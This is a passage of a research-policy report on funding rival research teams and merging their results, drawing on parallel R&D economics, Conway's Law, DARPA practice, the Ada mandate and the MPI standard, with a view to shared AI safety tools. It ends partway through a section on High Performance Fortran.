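# Funding many research teams first and integrating them later: the record, and what it means for shared AI safety tools

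## What it means to fund rival teams and integrate them later

Research agencies often pay several teams to work on one problem in different ways. In some programmes the funder also wants the work to end up as a single thing that other people can use, such as a programming language, a technical standard or a set of software. The US Defense Department tried this with programming languages in the 1970s. Funders of AI safety research are now trying it with alignment tools, meaning the software and formal languages that researchers use to test, inspect and verify AI systems. Funders back many approaches because nobody knows at the outset which will work, and they eventually ask for a single result because a dozen incompatible tools are not much use to anyone.

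The portfolio phase is the period in which the funder pays for different approaches. The convergence phase comes later, when the results have to become one system, language, standard or toolkit. A funder may announce the convergence phase on the first day or think of it only when the portfolio phase is nearly over.

Rival teams' work can converge in four ways. Selection means choosing one team's design and dropping the rest. Merging means combining several designs into a new one. A common interface is an agreed way for separately built parts to exchange data or call each other. It leaves each part's internal design alone, just as makers of kettles and lamps have to agree only on the plug. Finally, the funder can pay an integrator, a team whose job is to make other teams' parts work together. Real programmes mix these methods. An integrator, for instance, usually ends up writing a common interface.

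This report counts a convergence phase as successful if the result works outside the teams that built it and other people use it after the funding ends. A joint demonstration and a final report describing an integrated system are not enough, because a year later nobody may be running that system. The second condition, adoption after funding, is harder to meet because funded teams have a contractual reason to use each other's work during the programme. It is also a harsh test, since a programme that leaves no tool in use may still have taught the field a lot and been worth the money.

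### Why funders start with many teams

The economist Richard Nelson developed the standard argument for parallel teams at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as part of its work on Air Force research policy. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects when developers sought a large technical advance, nobody could say which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through and criticises a small example about a fighter aircraft from Nelson's 1961 journal article.

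In the example, a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 0.4, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design, which has a probability of 0.6, needs another $100 million and 50 months. A funder who builds one prototype has to finish that design either way, and on average spends $90 million and waits 58 months. A funder who builds two and continues with the better one spends $88 million and waits 50.8 months on average. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having at least one good design from 40 to 64 per cent, which cuts the average cost of finishing the design by $12 million. Each prototype beyond the second raises average spending but shortens the average wait. Nelson priced a month of delay at $1 million, and at that price three prototypes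 are best.

Scherer's main objection is that Nelson compared parallel work only with a single attempt. A funder could also build one prototype at a time, finishing it if it is good and starting another if it is not. With up to three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but it takes 65.7 months. The case for parallel teams therefore depends on what delay costs. At Nelson's $1 million a month, the one-at-a-time plan costs about $146 million including delay, against about $137 million for three prototypes at once. If finishing early were worth little, the one-at-a-time plan would be cheaper.

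Finishing the atomic bomb early was worth a great deal. US authorities initially backed five ways of producing fissionable material, each with an expected cost of about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five by apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, and a funder who had chosen one method early might well have chosen it. The authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

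### How many teams are enough

Nelson's fighter comes in only two grades. Suppose instead that the quality of each team's result follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), that the teams are independent of each other, and that the funder keeps the best result. The expected quality of the best of n teams, in standard deviations above the mean, is

$$e(n) = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

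where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below x. For one team this is 0. For 4 teams it is 1.03, for 8 it is 1.42 and for 16 it is 1.77. So the first three extra teams add about a third of a standard deviation each, the next four about a tenth each, and the eight after that about 0.04 each. Each added team helps, but less and less.

These figures depend heavily on the teams' attempts being independent. Scherer points out that independence can fail when a single organisation launches all the attempts and favours certain broad approaches, as many research programmes do. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) raises the same concern about teams of AI agents. Its instructions for the agent in charge include the warning that "two workers grinding the same idea is one bet at double the price". If the teams' results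 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the gain from having many teams is about 71 per cent of what it would be with independent teams, and sixteen such teams do no better than six independent ones.

The bell curve may also be the wrong shape, because profits from innovations are heavily skewed. In the samples Scherer cites, the top tenth account for between 48 and 93 per cent of the total. When payoffs are this skewed, extra attempts remain worthwhile for much longer. Scherer simulated this by throwing darts at a board of 100 skewed payoffs, averaging about $7,000 each, and found that when a throw cost $4,000 or less, the best plan was to throw at least 100 times. But the simulation adds up every payoff hit, which suits a drug company that can sell several drugs. A funder who has to finish with one system cannot add the runners-up to the total in the same way, so the case for very large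 portfolios is weaker here than Scherer's figures suggest.

### What it costs to join the designs

Choosing a winner takes little work once the results are in, but merging designs takes a lot, because any two may differ in their data formats, in what they mean by a term, or in what the tool is for. Among n designs there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to reconcile, so 4 designs make 6 pairs and 22 designs make 231. Having 22 is realistic, since the UK's Safeguarded AI programme planned to draw one theory from that many projects. With a common interface, each design needs only one adapter, a piece of code that translates between the design and the interface, so 22 designs need 22 adapters.

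To see how this affects the best number of teams, we can express both costs in the same units as quality. In this invented example, each team costs 0.05 standard deviations to fund, and each pair of designs costs 0.02 to reconcile. Selection is then worth e(n) − 0.05n, and merging is worth e(n) − 0.05n − 0.02 × n(n−1)/2.

| Teams | Expected best | Pairs | Selection, after costs | Merging, after costs |
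|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 28 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 120 | 0.97 | −1.43 |

Selection does best with 10 teams and merging with 5. If the funder pays 0.02 per adapter instead of 0.02 per pair, the best number is 8. Other prices would change these numbers, but adding a cost per pair cannot raise the best number of teams.

The calculation relies on three assumptions that are not quite right: that the funder can recognise the best result, that a merged design is only as good as the best design that went into it, and that every pair takes the same work. A merged design could beat all of the originals if one team has the better notation and another the better compiler. Some pairs of designs need little reconciling, and a committee can settle a dispute for everybody at once. All of that favours merging. An integrator moves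 the work of reconciling the pairs onto one payroll, but the total falls only if the integrator gets the other teams to accept an interface. I think the arithmetic still supports a modest conclusion, that a funder who means to merge should start with fewer teams than one who means to pick a winner, or should settle more between the teams beforehand.

### When to fix the standard

Somebody has to decide what a common interface will specify and when to fix it, even though this option seems the best value of the four. David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, modelled this problem for nuclear power plants. Fixing a standard early prevents people from learning by trying other designs, but if they wait too long, each design will already have staff, suppliers and users attached to it.

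The best time to integrate depends on the technology. *Diversité, sélection et standardisation* describes two kinds of learning. Learning from diversity comes from trying different things, and learning from standardisation comes from everyone working on the same thing. It argues that the value of each changes as a technology develops, so policy has to be able to shift from one to the other. Cowan and Foray add that simulation and electronic networks make it affordable to maintain alternative designs for longer, which is probably a reason to integrate software later. But lower costs don't prevent entrenchment, and they may make it worse because each design has longer to gather users.

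The first compilers for Fortran and COBOL, which translated programs in those languages into machine instructions, appeared in the 1950s. By 1968 they were historical curiosities with no resemblance to designs of the time, according to *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968). The big improvements came when new groups entered the field, first a university team and then independent software houses, and a standard compiler design set as early as 1957 would have shut them out.

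One compromise is to fix the interface between the parts early and let each team design the inside of its own part freely. Teams can then keep learning about their own parts, but they learn much less about whether the system was divided into the right parts. Conway's article gives a reason to expect that the first division will be hard to change.

### Why systems resemble the organisations that build them

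Melvin Conway argued that an organisation that designs a system will reproduce its own communication structure in that system. A system can be drawn as a set of parts, with lines between those that exchange data. If a line connects two parts, the groups that designed them must have agreed on how the exchange works, so they must have communicated. If the groups had nothing to negotiate, the parts have no connection. The diagram of the system therefore matches the diagram of the organisation, except that one group may have designed several parts.

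In one of Conway's examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. In another, two military services had orders to develop a common weapon system and, after great effort, "produced a copy of their organization chart".

The *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because, as Conway later recalled, it had not proved its thesis. The computer magazine *Datamation* published it instead, and Fred Brooks named the idea Conway's Law in *The Mythical Man-Month*. The rejection was partly fair. The article's weaker claim, that two connected parts imply two groups in contact, is close to a truism. The stronger claim, that the organisation shapes the design, needs a further premise, which Conway put in a footnote: a design group will almost never compromise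 its own design to suit another group unless it absolutely has to.

That footnote matters for convergence because rival teams in a portfolio phase have little reason to talk to each other. If Conway is right, their designs will not fit together. The funder then asks groups that dislike compromising to build a single system, although no one has negotiated how its parts should connect.

Later evidence mostly supports the pattern inside firms. *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared pairs of software products that did the same job, one from a commercial firm and one from an open-source community of volunteers scattered across many employers. It used the dependencies between components in the source code to measure how far a change in one component could spread to others. The open-source product was more modular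 in every pair, by up to a factor of eight, as Conway would predict for software made by a looser organisation.

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies for evidence that organisational ties match technical dependencies. Among descriptive studies of industries and firms, 70 per cent strongly supported such a match, 22 per cent partly supported it and 8 per cent did not support it. Among descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of them about software, 56 per cent did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this difference to digital tools, which let people coordinate without the ties that a firm provides. This result need not contradict the matched pairs, because a community can produce modular software overall while strangers work on closely connected code within it. Colfer and Baldwin also stress that a match does not show what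 caused it, since a technical design can shape an organisation as well as the reverse.

*Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025) studied 50 open-source systems and argues that, as they mature, their established interfaces filter what newcomers can contribute, much as managers enforce boundaries in a firm. The statistical pattern is better supported than this interpretation. If the interpretation is right, an interface that people already use can hold a system together without a central authority, which would be good news for a funder whose authority ends with the grant. It is still unclear whether AI agents change this. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) suggests that the way people delegate work to agents may also shape software, and proposes a test of this but does not run it.

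The funder has to decide how much contact the teams should have. Nelson's argument is a reason to keep them independent, so that their mistakes differ, but Conway's is a reason to keep them in contact, so that their designs fit together. Contact can help even in the portfolio phase, because, as Scherer notes, the case for running teams in parallel is stronger when they learn from each other as they work. But teams that talk constantly may settle on the same idea.

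### How a DARPA programme runs

Many of the programmes that have tried this belong to DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958. According to DARPA's archive page, its programmes last three to five years on average, and about 100 programme managers run roughly 250 of them at any given time. The managers generally stay four or five years, and their badges carry an expiry date, according to *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), the agency's admiring account of its own methods.

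A DARPA programme starts with a manager's idea. The manager must answer a standard set of questions about it, including what it will cost and what "midterm and final 'exams'" will show whether it is working. The agency's director and deputy director then decide whether to fund it. If they do, DARPA publishes a call for proposals and signs contracts with several teams, which it calls performers. The manager sets milestones at the start, and the work usually runs in phases, with a decision at the end of each about who continues. DARPA also ends work early, as it did in 2015 with a satellite launch vehicle after tests showed that the propellant was dangerously volatile. When it cuts a contract short, it pays for the work done and a final report. Other agencies have similar powers. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) studied how staff at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency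 modelled on DARPA, cut, extend or end projects.

This suits Nelson's advice very well, because the agency looks at several approaches early and can drop the poor ones before they become expensive. It is less suited to getting results adopted after the funding ends. The programme manager is primarily responsible for getting results into use, but one manager quoted by DARPA says this may take five or ten years, which is longer than most programmes last or most managers stay. When a programme ends, the money goes to other priorities and, according to the archive page, the people who ran it "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work".

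The agency also lacks a good record of what happened next. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 150 programmes that DARPA completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) credits DARPA with some successes in passing technology to military users. But in a passage quoted in Defense One's *GAO* (2015), the auditors wrote that the agency "relegates technology transition to a secondary priority". They could not report reliably on the whole set of programmes because DARPA defined and assessed its outcomes inconsistently. Anyone who wants to know whether a DARPA tool outlived its programme therefore has to look for its users.

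## Ada: the US Defense Department picks one programming language from four

The Defense Department believed that the software in American weapons in the early 1970s was written in hundreds of programming languages. Many were specific to a single project or contractor, and often only the original developer could maintain the system. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council study that the department requested, reports that the department's spending on computer systems rose by 51 per cent between 1968 and 1973 while hardware became much cheaper. In 1974 the Army, Navy and Air Force each proposed adopting a common language, but each wanted its own. The Pentagon's research director told them to work together, and in 1975 they formed the High Order Language Working Group. A high-order language is one like Fortran, in which a single instruction usually stands for several machine instructions.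 The group wanted one language for embedded computers, which are built into something larger, such as an aircraft or a missile.

### Writing the requirements first

The group wrote down what the language had to do before paying anyone to design it. David Fisher, its technical adviser, collected needs from the services and summarised them in a draft called Strawman. Woodenman, Tinman, Ironman and Steelman followed, each more definite than the last. Evans (1998) recalled in *Strawman, woodenman and tinman* that the group first sent a draft around the department and heard almost nothing back, then issued another version in mid-1975. Later drafts also went to companies and universities.

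Steelman is the Department of Defense's *Requirements for High Order Computer Programming Languages* (1978). Many of its demands are exact enough for a reviewer to check. A compiler must be able to work out the type of every variable (the kind of data it holds) before the program runs. The language must never convert one type to another without an explicit instruction. Every program must have a version that uses only 55 listed characters. Reviewers could disagree about other demands, such as the requirement that the language be "as small as possible consistent with the needs of the intended applications".

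The group also measured dozens of existing languages against the requirements. None passed, but the group concluded that a new language could meet nearly all the requirements. That result probably helped politically, since no service had to give up its own language for another service's.

### From seventeen proposals to one

The department asked for proposals in April 1977 and received 17, according to a history quoted in Kimball (2014), *HOLWG submissions*, an online discussion among Ada programmers. It paid four contractors to produce preliminary designs, each named after a colour. Green came from Cii Honeywell Bull, where Jean Ichbiah led the team. Red came from Intermetrics under Benjamin Brosgol, Blue from SofTech under John Goodenough, and Yellow from SRI International. The colours kept the firms' names out of the evaluation, according to a message in Spriggs (2017), *A Common Programming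 Language for the Department of Defense*. The field was so small that some reviewers must have guessed which firm produced which design. Still, the colours may have helped Green, whose team worked near Paris and was competing for an American military contract.

The department circulated the four designs widely, read the comments and kept Red and Green. Those two teams finished their designs, outsiders commented again, and in 1979 the department chose Green, which it named Ada after the mathematician Ada Lovelace. Selecting in stages fitted Nelson's advice on parallel projects, because a design on paper costs very little compared with the compilers, training and weapons software that follow.

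The losing designs still influenced Ada through its requirements. Steelman appeared after the four preliminary designs and contains eight requirements that the department added because those designs had shown the need for them, including a way for a program to wait for several signals at once and a way to mark variables that parallel processes share. The department also replaced its original model of parallel processing, which had proved inadequate for embedded computers. It did not record which team's work had prompted which change, so nobody can credit Blue or Yellow with a particular feature of Ada. But the two remaining teams had to meet the revised requirements, so a good idea from a rejected design could still reach Ada without anyone having to merge two languages.

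Some people and firms from the losing teams also stayed involved. By 1987 Goodenough had co-written a handbook for managers adopting Ada, and by 1996 Intermetrics was selling Ada products. A firm that loses the design contest has less reason to undermine the winning language if it can make money from it.

Choosing one design was not enough to guarantee one language, because compiler writers tend to add some features and leave others out, which produces dialects. Steelman therefore already included plans to validate compilers. To be validated, a compiler had to pass a conformance suite, a large set of test programs that checks whether it follows the standard. The suite worked as the department intended, but it tested only for correctness, so a compiler could pass and still produce code too slow for a missile.

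### Late compilers

The early compilers were poor. Ada debuted in 1980, and according to the National Research Council, production-quality compilers did not appear for several years. When they did, they were "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive". The department had published a standard without a usable reference implementation, which is working software that shows the standard can be built and lets people start using it immediately. C compilers were much easier to write and had a bigger market, so new processors usually got a C compiler first and an Ada compiler last.

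Although the department had agreed on one language, each service started its own project to fill the gap in tools. GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989) gives the costs. The Army spent about $33 million on a set of more than 70 tools, then ended the project after it cancelled the battlefield computers that were supposed to use them. The Air Force began a full programming environment but ran late and over budget, and finished only the compiler, for about $12 million. The Navy adapted the Army's tools to its own custom-built computers and expected to spend about $80 million.

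### The mandate and its waivers

The department made Ada compulsory while these projects were still under way. In June 1983 Richard DeLauer, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered that Ada become the single common language for mission-critical software, starting with programmes that entered advanced development in January 1984. The department never finalised the regulation behind that order. In 1987 it issued firmer rules in its *Computer Programming Language Policy* and a companion directive on weapons. These required Ada in weapons, intelligence, and command and control, and everywhere else unless another approved language would cost less over the software's lifetime. Congress then put the requirement into law. *Ada and C++*, a study of when to grant exemptions, reports that from June 1991 all the department's software had to be in Ada "where cost effective", unless a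 designated official exempted it.

A project that wanted to use a language other than Ada had to ask for a waiver. Few asked, and most of those that did got one. Between 1984 and 1987 the Air Force received five requests for major programmes and approved them all, while the Army approved four out of ten. The Navy received 43 requests between 1985 and 1987 for software on commercial computers. By July 1988 it had approved 23 and denied two, and most of the rest were pending. The Navy asked for no waivers for its custom-built computers until late 1988, because the Ada tools for them did not exist yet.

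The National Research Council counted only 31 waivers across all three services from 1992 to the time of its study. Since only a third of the high-order code in weapons was in Ada, far more than 31 projects must have needed one. The council concluded that many had ignored or manipulated the waiver rule. Some managers used Ada where it made no economic sense because they feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reports that Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge, consistently supported the mandate in public, but that neither Paige nor any other Pentagon official cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver.

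The department could hardly have enforced the rule, because it did not know which projects were using Ada. In October 1987 it gave GAO a list of 123 Ada projects, and by the following March another 75 had been found. GAO also found no project designed to measure whether Ada saved money over the long term, although saving money was the main reason for having a common language.

The council recommended that the department keep requiring Ada for what it called warfighting software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, but stop requiring it for payroll, logistics and other work where commercial products were plentiful. It also recommended that the department either spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support or drop the requirement completely. The department was then planning to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997. In 1997 Paige ended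 the mandate for both weapons and office software.

### How many languages were there?

The common claim that Ada helped cut the number of languages in the department from 450 to 37 relies on two uncertain figures that measure different things.

The larger figure comes from *A Common Programming Language for the Department of Defense* (Fisher, 1976), which said that the department used at least 450 general-purpose languages and dialects and that nobody knew whether the true number was 500 or 1,500. Hook, Brykczynski and colleagues (1995), in *A Survey of Computer Programming Languages Currently Used in the Department of Defense*, looked for the list behind this figure and could not find one. Fisher told them he did not recall any systematic count. Cost studies of the period had relied on reports about general-purpose computers, and weapon systems were exempt from that reporting. GAO put the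 number in 1974 at over 300 languages or versions of languages, without saying how they were counted.

Hook and colleagues arrived at the figure of 37 by contacting the offices that ran 281 weapon programmes and 38 large information systems. They counted only third-generation languages, such as Fortran and Ada, and counted versions separately but ignored minor dialects. They left out research laboratories, highly classified systems, commercial software and small programmes, where uncommon languages are likely to still be in use. They warned that their result was comparable with the older figure only in a general way.

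The number of languages probably did fall, but it is hard to say how much Ada contributed, because the computer industry was converging on fewer kinds of machine over the same years, which reduced the need for special languages. The survey's line counts are more informative, although they rest partly on size ranges that respondents ticked. Weapons contained about 148 million lines in general-purpose third-generation languages. Ada accounted for 33 per cent of these lines and C for 22 per cent, even though C had never been on the department's list of approved languages. In the information systems, Ada accounted for 22 per cent and COBOL for 59 per cent.

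### Was Ada a better language?

The National Research Council gathered the measured comparisons that existed in 1996. Three of the sources reported defects per thousand lines of code:

| Source | Software compared | Defects per 1,000 lines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeigler, 1995 | Compilers and tools, over a million lines in each language | Ada 0.10, C 0.68 | Ada $6.60 a line, C $10.50 |
| NASA, 1994–95 | Flight dynamics, 15 Ada projects among 120 | Ada 2.1, Fortran 4.8 | Ada 40% cheaper for the same function |
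| Reifer, 1996 | Embedded weapon systems | Ada 0.3, C 0.8, C++ 0.6 | Ada $150 a line, C $175 |
| Reifer, 1996 | Military information systems | Ada 3.0, C 6.0, C++ 4.0 | Ada $30 a line, C and C++ $25 |

Stephen Zeigler's study, the most careful, compared C and Ada code within one long-running product line with a stable and experienced staff. Ada needed about 16 per cent more lines per feature, and after correcting for that, C cost 1.37 times as much per feature and had 5.9 times as many defects. Zeigler also checked whether the C code was more complex or its programmers weaker, and found no sign that either explained the gap. But the study covered only one team at one company, Rational, which sold Ada compilers.

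NASA engineers first found that Ada projects were cheaper because they reused more code. They then applied the same approach to reuse in Fortran and got similar savings, so at least part of the benefit came from the way they worked rather than from the language. The difference in defects between Ada and Fortran projects remained.

Donald Reifer's figures come from a private database of 190 projects that outsiders could not check. A fourth source, Capers Jones, measured defects in telecommunications software per function point, a unit for counting what the software does for its users. He reported 0.14 defects per function point for C++, 0.17 for Ada and 0.29 for C. The council suspected that these figures mostly reflected Jones's assumptions about how many lines of each language make up a function point.

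The council judged that Ada led to fewer defects, but that the evidence on cost was too weak to support a conclusion. The judgement looks fair on these numbers, although two members of the council's committee came from firms that sold Ada products. Boeing, however, used Ada for most of the new software on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

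### Can a mandate create adoption?

Ada failed in the wider software market. The department had hoped that commercial programmers would adopt it too, which would have given the department cheap tools and plenty of trained staff. In the mid-1990s Ada accounted for about 2 per cent of American computer applications. In a sample of newspaper job advertisements, fewer than 3 per cent of the references to languages and tools were to Ada, while C and C++ each had over 23 per cent. Only six of the 53 leading US computer science programmes taught it. Programmers had a reason to avoid Ada because it could tie them to defence work. Universities had little reason to teach it because there were few Ada jobs and the compilers were expensive.

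Judged by adoption after funding, Ada succeeded. Its requirements described embedded military systems, and by 1994 weapons contained nearly 50 million lines of Ada, more than of any other language. Nextgov's *It's Ada vs. the commercial world* (1996) called its dominance in weapons and avionics "unchallenged", which overstates a one-third share, though Ada was the leading language there. It also spread to civilian systems with similar needs, including air traffic control and railways, where it is still used almost thirty years after the mandate ended.

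It is harder to say whether the mandate deserves the credit. Ada reached a third of weapons code in about a decade, which is a lot for a new language with bad compilers, and contractors probably would not have put up with those compilers voluntarily. The mandate also gave compiler firms a market, worth about $200 million a year by 1996. But once tens of millions of lines of Ada existed, the department needed Ada tools whether or not any rule required them, so Ada survived partly because old software was expensive to rewrite.

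C, by comparison, reached 22 per cent of weapons code even though the rules were against it, because it had cheap compilers, available programmers and ready-made software to connect to. The Ada mandate also led managers to turn down good tools for building user interfaces because the tools did not generate Ada. A vice-president of Rational told Keller, a defence technology journalist, that dropping the mandate might help Ada, because many engineers resented the language for being compulsory.

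Boeing provides the best evidence that there was demand for Ada where no rule required it. In 1985 the company was struggling with the many languages used on its 757 and 767 airliners, and it chose Ada after consulting its suppliers. Boeing and its suppliers spent years evaluating compilers and preparing staff, and Boeing wrote guidelines for a safe subset of the language. Ada ended up in 60 per cent of the systems on the 777. Boeing chose Ada voluntarily to solve the same problem the Pentagon had faced, but the Pentagon's money had paid for much of the groundwork.

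Most likely, the mandate gave Ada its first users while the language was still immature, and Ada lasted where it suited the work and had few commercial alternatives. A mandate binds only those who depend on its issuer. When work on Ada began, the Pentagon was a dominant buyer of software and could reasonably expect the market to follow. By the 1990s, the commercial market had outgrown the Pentagon's demand.

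### Ada and SPARK in 2026

The National Research Council had warned that without government support Ada would become a second-tier language like Jovial, an older Air Force language, but this was too pessimistic. Ada has had several new versions since, and its latest international standard dates from May 2023. One reason is GNAT, a free compiler that New York University wrote in the 1990s under an Air Force contract. GNAT shares much of its machinery with a widely used free C compiler, so it supports new processors early. The company formed to support GNAT commercially, now called AdaCore, is a leading supplier of Ada tools. The Pentagon got the cheap, good compiler it had needed in 1980 at about the time it gave up on the mandate.

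AdaCore also sells tools for SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal verification, which means a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. SPARK leaves out or restricts the features of Ada that make such proofs difficult. Programmers state what each part of the program requires and guarantees, and the tools try to prove that the code complies. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes a product the company now offers that checks AI-written code this way. If AI writes more of the code, a shortage of Ada programmers may matter less than it did in the 1990s, but there is no good evidence on this yet.

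There is little independent evidence of how widely Ada is used today. CIE's *New VDC Strategy Research Finds Memory-Safe Languages Cut Costs* (2026) reports that Ada, SPARK and Rust ranked highest for safety and security in a survey of more than 500 people who make decisions about embedded software. That article is an advertorial, and a good reputation for safety doesn't show how many people use a language. Rust, a newer language that also prevents many memory errors, competes for the same work, and AdaCore already sells compilers for both Ada and Rust. In November 2026, AdaCore announced a collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University researchers on Verus, a tool for formally verifying Rust programs (Barker, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*, 2026).

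## MPI and High Performance Fortran: two parallel-programming standards, one adopted

High Performance Fortran appeared in 1993 and MPI in 1994. Both were standards for programming parallel computers, but only MPI caught on. Nobody could order scientists to use either one, the way the Pentagon could order its contractors to use Ada.

A parallel computer splits a calculation among many processors. In many of the large scientific machines of about 1990, each processor had its own memory and could not read another's, so the processors exchanged data by sending messages. Each manufacturer supplied its own software for this, such as Intel's NX, nCUBE's Vertex and Thinking Machines' CMMD. A program that used one manufacturer's software would not run on another manufacturer's computer.

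Several groups wrote portable libraries, collections of ready-made routines that hid these differences. Argonne National Laboratory had p4 and Chameleon. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had PICL and, with university partners, PVM. Argonne and GMD, a German research centre, had PARMACS. Anthony Skjellum, then at Lawrence Livermore, had Zipcode, Edinburgh had CHIMP, and a company called Parasoft sold Express. Scientists now had to choose a library as well as a machine. Public money paid for most of this work, so it amounted to a portfolio phase, although no single funder had planned it.

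### What sending a message involves

Suppose a program tracks the temperature at 1,000 points along a metal rod. At each step it replaces every temperature, except those at the two ends, with the average of its neighbours. Processor 0 holds points 1 to 500 and processor 1 holds points 501 to 1,000. Nearly every point has both neighbours on its own processor, but point 500 needs the temperature at point 501, and point 501 needs the one at point 500. At each step, then, each processor has to send the other one number. Written in C with the standard that eventually won, half of that exchange looks like this:

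```c
/* on processor 0 */
MPI_Send(&t[500], 1, MPI_DOUBLE, 1, 7, MPI_COMM_WORLD);

/* on processor 1 */
MPI_Recv(&left, 1, MPI_DOUBLE, 0, 7, MPI_COMM_WORLD, &status);
```

The first three items in each call give the location, count and type of the values. The fourth is the number of the other processor, and the fifth is a tag, here 7, which the programmer picks to tell messages apart. The sixth is a communicator, which names the group of processors taking part.

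Walker (1992), in *Standards for Message-Passing in a Distributed Memory Environment*, defined a blocking send as one that halts the sender until the whole message has been received. If both processors in this exchange use a blocking send before receiving, each waits for the other forever. A nonblocking send lets the processor keep calculating, but the programmer must not change the number until it has been sent. The libraries shared the general idea of message passing but differed in the names of their routines and in their exact rules for sending and receiving.

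### Merging the libraries

Walker's report describes an April 1992 workshop in Williamsburg, Virginia, sponsored by the Center for Research on Parallel Computing, a US academic centre. The workshop drew 68 people from universities, government laboratories and computer companies. Developers of p4, PARMACS, PVM, PICL and Express gave talks, as did staff from Intel, IBM, Cray, Thinking Machines and Meiko.

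Some participants doubted that a standard was worth having. They argued that when moving a program to a new parallel machine, replacing the message calls took almost no time compared with making the program correct and fast. Others worried about setting a standard while people were still unsure what it should do. But the talks showed that most people already agreed on what it should contain, and the meeting set up a working group of about 30 under Jack Dongarra, one of PVM's developers. The group decided against "anointing" an existing library, choosing what this report calls merging over selection.

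The workshop also had to choose how close to the hardware the standard should be. Machines varied too much for a low-level standard to run efficiently on all of them, so the workshop favoured an intermediate level, on which others could build simpler tools.

In November 1992 Dongarra, Rolf Hempel of GMD, Anthony Hey and David Walker proposed a first draft of the Message Passing Interface (MPI). According to the MPI Forum's *Background of MPI-1.0*, they mainly wanted to start a discussion. The draft covered messages between two processors but not collective operations, in which a whole group of processors takes part, for example to add up a number from each one.

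That same month the working group adopted the procedures of the High Performance Fortran Forum, which was finishing its own standard. For the first nine months of 1993 the working group met for two days every six weeks, with subcommittees and email discussion in between. About 60 people from 40 organisations, including most of the major manufacturers, took part. Anyone in the field could join, and no official standards body backed the effort.

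The participants' employers presumably paid much of the cost. Wagener's notes (1992) on the Fortran forum's rules record a rule of one person per organisation and an attendance fee. The European Commission's Esprit research programme supported some of the European work. The MPI Forum presented a full draft in November 1993, took public comments until April 1994 and released the standard that May.

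MPI's designers took features from at least eleven earlier systems. The easiest to trace is the communicator, which grew out of Zipcode. If the rod program calls someone else's mathematics library, and that library also tags its messages with a 7, the library could receive a temperature meant for the main program. A communicator prevents this by giving each part of the program a private channel, so people could write parallel libraries without knowing what tags their users would choose.

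The Forum also left some features out. PVM could start new processes during a run, but MPI could not until its second version. The workshop had also discussed standards for parallel file access and debugging tools, but these were postponed or taken up elsewhere. *The Design of a Standard Message-Passing Interface for Distributed Memory Concurrent Computers* (Walker, 1994) describes the result as "based largely on current practice".

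Merging made the standard large, with 128 routines in the first version. William Gropp of Argonne, who helped create MPI, defended its size in *Learning from the Success of MPI*, arguing that users can write many programs with as few as six routines. An early poll found that nearly every routine had at least one user, though nobody used them all.

The Forum merged eleven systems, although by the arithmetic at the start of this report their 55 pairs should have been far too many. It succeeded because most pairs needed little reconciling. It also helped that people behind several of the rival libraries were designing the replacement.

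### MPICH: writing the code alongside the text

Ada went for years without a good compiler, but MPI had a working implementation almost from the beginning, because Gropp and Ewing Lusk offered in November 1992 to write one that would follow the draft as it changed. *A High-Performance, Portable Implementation of the MPI Message Passing Interface Standard* (1996), by Gropp, Lusk and colleagues, describes how they built on p4 and Chameleon, which already ran on many machines, and had the first draft working within a few days. They later adapted Zipcode's code for collective operations. They called the result MPICH, where "CH" stands for Chameleon.

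The specification changed at every meeting, so the programmers had to keep revising finished work. But the Forum learned quickly which proposals were hard to implement, and users could try ideas before the Forum finalized them. When the standard came out in May 1994, MPICH was complete, free and fast. The US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and ARPA, as DARPA was then called, all contributed money.

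MPICH also helped manufacturers, because its programmers put the hardware-specific code in a separate lower layer. A company could write its own version of that layer and keep everything above it. Convex, Intel, SGI and Meiko did so, and got fast versions of MPI with much less work than starting from scratch. Gropp and Lusk's *Implementing MPI* reports that implementers met at Argonne in September 1994, partly to see whether they could pool more of their effort.

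### High Performance Fortran: leaving the messages to the compiler

The designers of High Performance Fortran, or HPF, wanted to spare scientists from writing messages at all. The whole update of the rod, for any number of processors, would look like this:

```fortran
      REAL T(1000), TNEW(1000)
!HPF$ DISTRIBUTE T(BLOCK)
!HPF$ ALIGN TNEW(I) WITH T(I)
      TNEW(2:999) = 0.5 * (T(1:998) + T(3:1000))
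```

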